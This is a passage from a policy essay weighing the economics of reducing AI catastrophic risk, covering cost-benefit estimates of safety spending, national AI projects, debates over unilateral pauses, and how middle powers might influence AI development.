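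The expertise gained from building a national model may be more useful than the model itself. A government whose engineers have trained a large model can better judge a developer's safety claims or inspect a data centre under a treaty, but only if some of those engineers later work for regulators and testing institutes. Diverting money from safety research is a smaller concern than diverting staff, because most of the money comes from industrial policy and would otherwise probably go to data centres. AI safety specialists are scarce, and a national programme that hired them to raise its model's test scores could set safety work back even if it took nothing from the safety budget.

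## Whether reducing the risk is still worthwhile if key premises are weak

Keeping AI safety specialists on catastrophic risk makes sense only if their work does some good, and critics dispute most of the premises behind that work. Superintelligence may be further away than the labs expect, it may be easy to control, or outsiders may have no influence over the people building it. Refuting one of these premises usually doesn't show that the work is pointless, though people often conclude that it does. But if any of a few particular premises is wrong, the work does harm.

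### Three numbers multiplied together

The usual argument for reducing a risk is a product:

value of the work = chance that the danger arises × share of it that the work removes × what is at stake

American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay, or give up in wages, for a slightly lower risk of dying. At that value, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk, the chance falls by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per American, without counting people in other countries or people born later.

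| Premise weakened tenfold | Chance of the danger | Share removed | At stake | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | $3.4 quadrillion | $3.4 trillion |
| The danger is less likely | 1% | 1% | $3.4 quadrillion | $340 billion |
| The work is less effective | 10% | 0.1% | $3.4 quadrillion | $340 billion |
| Lives are worth less | 10% | 1% | $340 trillion | $340 billion |
| All three | 1% | 0.1% | $340 trillion | $3.4 billion |

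Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put world spending on AI safety below $100 million a year, but they rely on an estimate from 2020. The total must be well above that now. A single American funder, Open Philanthropy, has since planned to spend about $40 million in five months on technical research alone, and the AI companies have their own safety teams. Nobody knows the exact total, but suppose it is $10 billion a year, a hundred times Shulman and Thornley's limit. A decade of that spending would cost $100 billion, less than a third of what the work is worth if any one premise is weakened tenfold. If two premises are weakened by that much, the work is worth only $34 billion, and the spending would be too high.

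A critic therefore has to show how much weaker a premise is, and how much of the case for reducing the risk remains as a result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes an argument that does not do this, which is roughly: AI threatens human existence only because of human frailty, society can reduce the threat by reducing that frailty, and it has other good reasons to do so, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios such as an AI takeover. According to the paper, that conclusion is open to debate. If general work on human frailty removed 90% of a 10% risk, specialists would still face a 1% risk, as in the second row of the table. Removing a hundredth of that remaining risk would still be worth $340 billion.

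A premise that is certainly false reduces the product to zero only for the danger that depends on it. For example, a superintelligence that could never disarm a nuclear power might still help create a pandemic.

### How well spending works

The share of the risk that the work removes is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. The economist Charles Jones tries several values for it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

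In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. They spend on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. At that point

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of income they spend on safety, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With low values of 0.01 for *η* and 1% for *δ*, and 180 for *v*, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of income.

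The full calculation needs more assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and that no amount of spending could remove more than half. It gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
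| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

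The spending level in the March 2025 version of these results seems far too high by its own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model probably measures the value of life in single years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. When the full cost is included, the first dollar spent at the baseline returns about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero.

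Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimate of it. But this figure assumes that the payments would remove the risk completely, and doesn't show how much they could actually reduce it.

A break-even calculation avoids some of these problems. Spending $100 billion over a decade breaks even if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by $100 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion, or about 3 in 100,000. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of only about 1.2 in 100,000. But under that baseline, the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth, even though the cheapest and best measures are probably still available in a field this small. If early spending worked ten times as well as he assumes, the first dollar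 would return about $4. On this evidence, spending several billion dollars a year looks like a good bet, but spending several percent of GDP does not unless someone can show what the money would do.

### The case without the far future

Longtermists, who give great weight to the long-run future, argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, so a policy would be worth almost any sacrifice even if it reduced the risk only slightly. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use this argument, because many citizens reject its main premise and a government that accepted it would have to impose sacrifices on people alive today that voters would never tolerate. They drop the premise and instead apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution.

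They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these give about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

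Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value it cautiously:

1. At least five in nine people would die in a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
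3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit comes after ten years and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefits, or $517 billion, go to people who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if later generations don't count. With less cautious assumptions (a 0.5-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

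The weak point is again the estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a judgement, and it is much more optimistic than Jones's baseline, under which $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 points. If the danger were ten times smaller and the measures removed the same share of it, the cautious estimate of the benefit would drop to $65 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test. Under the less cautious assumptions, it would still be worth about $800 billion, twice its cost.

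But the AI part accounts for only up to $10 billion of the $400 billion, and by the cautious method it needs to lower the risk by only about 0.0015 points to be worthwhile. Most of the money goes to pandemic measures, which Shulman and Thornley think are justified by the chance of another pandemic like Covid-19 alone. So a government that dismissed all concerns about superintelligence would still have reason to fund most of the package.

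Ignoring the far future also reduces safety less than one might expect, because the best measures come first and later ones partly duplicate them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus escapes and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. An early-warning system that halves the second chance would do the same on its own, but once the laboratories are safer it cuts the risk by only 0.25 points.

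### Thorstad's objection to very high valuations

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the premise that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable, which Shulman and Thornley do not rely on. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that believing the risk is high does not support this premise and may weaken it.

If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, forever, it will survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk would guarantee survival through this century, with four more expected after it, so the gain is one century. If the risk is 1% per century, the expected number rises from 99 to 100, which is the same gain. In general, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* times the value of one century, however high the risk is. A century of human life is worth a great deal, but far less than the trillions of future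 lives in longtermist calculations.

The higher valuations depend on what Thorstad calls the time of perils, the idea that the danger is high now and will soon become very low for good. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, survivors can expect about 10,000 more centuries, so removing this century's risk adds about 2,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown why the risk should fall so far and stay there. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he adds that well-known estimates treat a small cut in the total risk over all future time as modest, though it would require enormous reductions in century after century. He says these estimates also ignore the other dangers that would remain and overestimate the future population.

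A common reply is that a well-controlled superintelligence could end the time of perils by defending people against every other danger. The valuation then depends on another disputed premise about AI. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that people need only give the time of perils some weight, not be confident in it. At a 1% chance, that possibility alone means that removing this century's risk would gain about 20 centuries in expectation, far more than the single century in Thorstad's model. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the least supported number in the calculation, and a person could defend almost any project in the same way.

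Little of this affects the cost-benefit case, which counts only people now living or soon to be born. Other dangers might kill some of the people AI safety saves, but a risk of 2% a decade hardly changes the result. Thorstad's doubts about the size of the risk are a bigger problem for the case. He has argued in a series of blog posts that leading estimates are exaggerated. If they are ten times too high, the cautious estimate of the benefit falls below the cost of the package.

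### Premises that decide between benefit and harm

All these objections shrink the benefit of a working safeguard towards zero, but none of them could make the safeguard harmful. By contrast, starting, stopping or speeding up a national project can lower the risk if a premise is true and raise it if that premise is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American crash programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if China were going to race anyway, and raise it by 6 points if China would otherwise have held back. The programme reduces the risk on average only if the chance that China would race anyway is above 75%. At exactly 75%, campaigning for the programme has no expected value, even though the programme would change the risk considerably in either case. If AI were a tenth as dangerous, the effects would be 0.2 and 0.6 points, and the threshold would still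 be 75%. Resolving a disagreement about how dangerous AI is may therefore not help determine whether the programme is a good idea.

However, if the government could settle the question about China before deciding, it would start the programme only in the 75% of cases where doing so helps, which would lower the average risk by 1.5 points. Intelligence work and research on Chinese policy are therefore most useful in the cases where lobbying for or against a project would achieve the least.

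In the autumn of 2026 AI researchers and bloggers had a similar argument about companies. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised a strategy he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", in which people who think their company is building something that could end the world resign at once and warn the public. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. He argues that careful companies need a lead so that they can take precautions, and that if they paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are his own.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people need a very good reason to keep making something that might kill everyone, so the burden of proof is on those who continue.

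Decker and Mowshowitz disagree partly about what other developers would do after a pause, and Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a way to act without knowing who is right. One company would stop its frontier training, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody followed. It would lose a few months if its rivals kept training, as Decker expects, but otherwise the pause would spread. A government could try the same thing with a national project or with the labs it regulates. Irving concedes that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, and governments may be no more likely to.

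### Whether safety work can backfire

Some measures seem useful whatever China does and whoever builds the AI. In September 2025 about 80 officials and experts met at the US Capitol to look for such measures. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI was feasible and broadly agreed on "no-regrets" steps instead. These included giving the government its own ability to test advanced models, planning and war-gaming for a loss of control, and setting up secure channels for companies to report incidents. None of these steps requires a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Forethought similarly prefers measures that help whether there is one project or several.

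"No regrets" is a little too strong, and how much too strong varies with the measure.

Tools for verifying an agreement have the fewest drawbacks. If countries never reach an agreement, the tools will have cost some money. Using them could expose secrets, but governments can decide later whether to take that risk. The tools are also more useful to a country that wants to hold back than to one that wants to cheat.

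Securing AI projects keeps powerful models from terrorists under nearly any assumption. But it protects reckless projects as well as careful ones. If countries relied on threats of sabotage to restrain each other's projects, very strong defences could also leave a frightened rival with no milder way to stop a project than a missile strike.

Testing and safety research can also do subtler harm by making racing look acceptable. In Alexander's "plan C", for example, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that care about safety go as fast as they can, build dangerous AI well ahead of everyone else, and then use their lead to make it safe, releasing it at the last possible moment. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this is in practice the same as racing for national dominance, because in both plans people who believe they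 are the good side speed up so that the bad side doesn't get there first. He proposes the old moral test of asking whether the world would be better if everyone behaved that way. Every government would race if each trusted only its own safety researchers.

His objection shows that safety can serve as an excuse, but not how often it does or how much harm results. Suppose a government has a 40% chance of starting a superintelligence project, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% with the project and 5% without it. The overall risk is then 11%. If safety research lowers the risk with the project to 15% and the government's plans stay the same, the overall risk falls to 9%. The research increases the overall risk only if its reassuring effect raises the chance of a project above 60%. That would be a large effect, since the decision also depends on China, money and politicians' ambitions, but it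 is possible, particularly if the project's own staff do the research and announce the results. In Gan's race model, labs that have to do more safety work also race harder, which offsets part of the benefit.

The value of safety testing depends largely on whether a bad result can stop the project. If it can't, good results are useful mainly for public relations. Safety researchers who worry about contributing to an AI race can ask, before they join, for the power to stop the work. If they don't get it, they can work on verification or for an outside testing body instead.

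### Changing the work when a premise fails

Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb. People working to reduce a danger, rather than to build a weapon, can instead keep working on the problem but change their approach. Leicht urged AI safety advocates outside the United States and China to do this in January 2026, five months before he estimated the cost of a shared frontier project.

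In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argued that the premise that middle powers can substantially influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier AI had failed. The European Union had repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and he expected companies to ask Washington for help if any of its rules became a real burden. He suspected that most powerful decision-makers had never heard of the campaign for AI "red lines" at the United Nations. He found only one honest account of what real influence would take, from the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. In that account, middle powers would threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure, and he thought every member of such a coalition would be tempted to defect.

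Leicht claims that the work not only achieves little but also does harm. American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as "European-style", and governments at home stop listening to advisers who would use the country's bargaining power for a global mission. The same small group of people also can't easily do both kinds of work, so working on treaties leaves them less time for the other kind.

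Leicht wants most of these organisations to turn to how their own countries use AI and cope with it. Criminals and terrorists may strike rich middle powers early, because these countries are worth attacking and their governments are paying less attention. A European government that can't control American models has good reason to pay for defences against them, which other countries could also use. Middle powers could also lose jobs and tax revenue to foreign AI companies that they can't tax. If they felt threatened enough, they might cut off parts of the chip supply or be drawn into wars, which would make the arrival of superintelligence more dangerous for everyone. Leicht would leave some organisations working on global rules, partly so that the new ones have someone to disagree with.

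Some replies reject the choice between national interest and global safety. Oladimeji, who writes about AI policy from Nigeria, says the two "are not separable". A Nigerian official who understands how people misuse AI and how oversight fails can protect citizens at home, and is also more likely to contribute something useful to international negotiations. Other replies reject the premise. Forethought's plan for middle powers, for instance, includes using their leverage to influence how a superintelligence behaves.

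The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from the autumn of 2026, offers about $10 million for work in this area, covering both approaches. It will fund work on building leverage, which Leicht, one of its advisers, favours, as well as work on using leverage to make AI safer and on helping the great powers coordinate. As evidence that middle powers have already mattered, it cites the EU's binding rules for frontier companies, Britain's AI safety institute, which other countries copied, and a research agenda that Singapore drew up with American and Chinese scientists.

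The British institute is the best of these examples, since it helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before release. It had expertise that the American company wanted, and it didn't compel anyone. This supports Leicht's doubts about forcing the labs to change, but it also shows that a middle power can influence them by offering expertise. His claim that the old work is harmful has weaker support, mostly his impressions of how politicians see the safety movement. If that work is merely ineffective, it makes sense to move most people to other work and leave a few in case the politics change, but if it is harmful, even those few should stop, which Leicht doesn't argue.

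One premise of Leicht's advice can also turn a benefit into harm. He complains that safety advocates have been slow to support European frontier models for the "bad reason" that these might add another competitor to the race. That is a bad reason to hesitate over a model as far behind as Switzerland's Apertus, but it is one of the best reasons for caution about a project that could reach the frontier, such as the $500 billion one that Reed presents Leicht as recommending in the introduction to a later interview. An adviser who has won a government's trust by putting the national interest first will find this concern awkward to raise, but should probably raise it before the government orders the chips.
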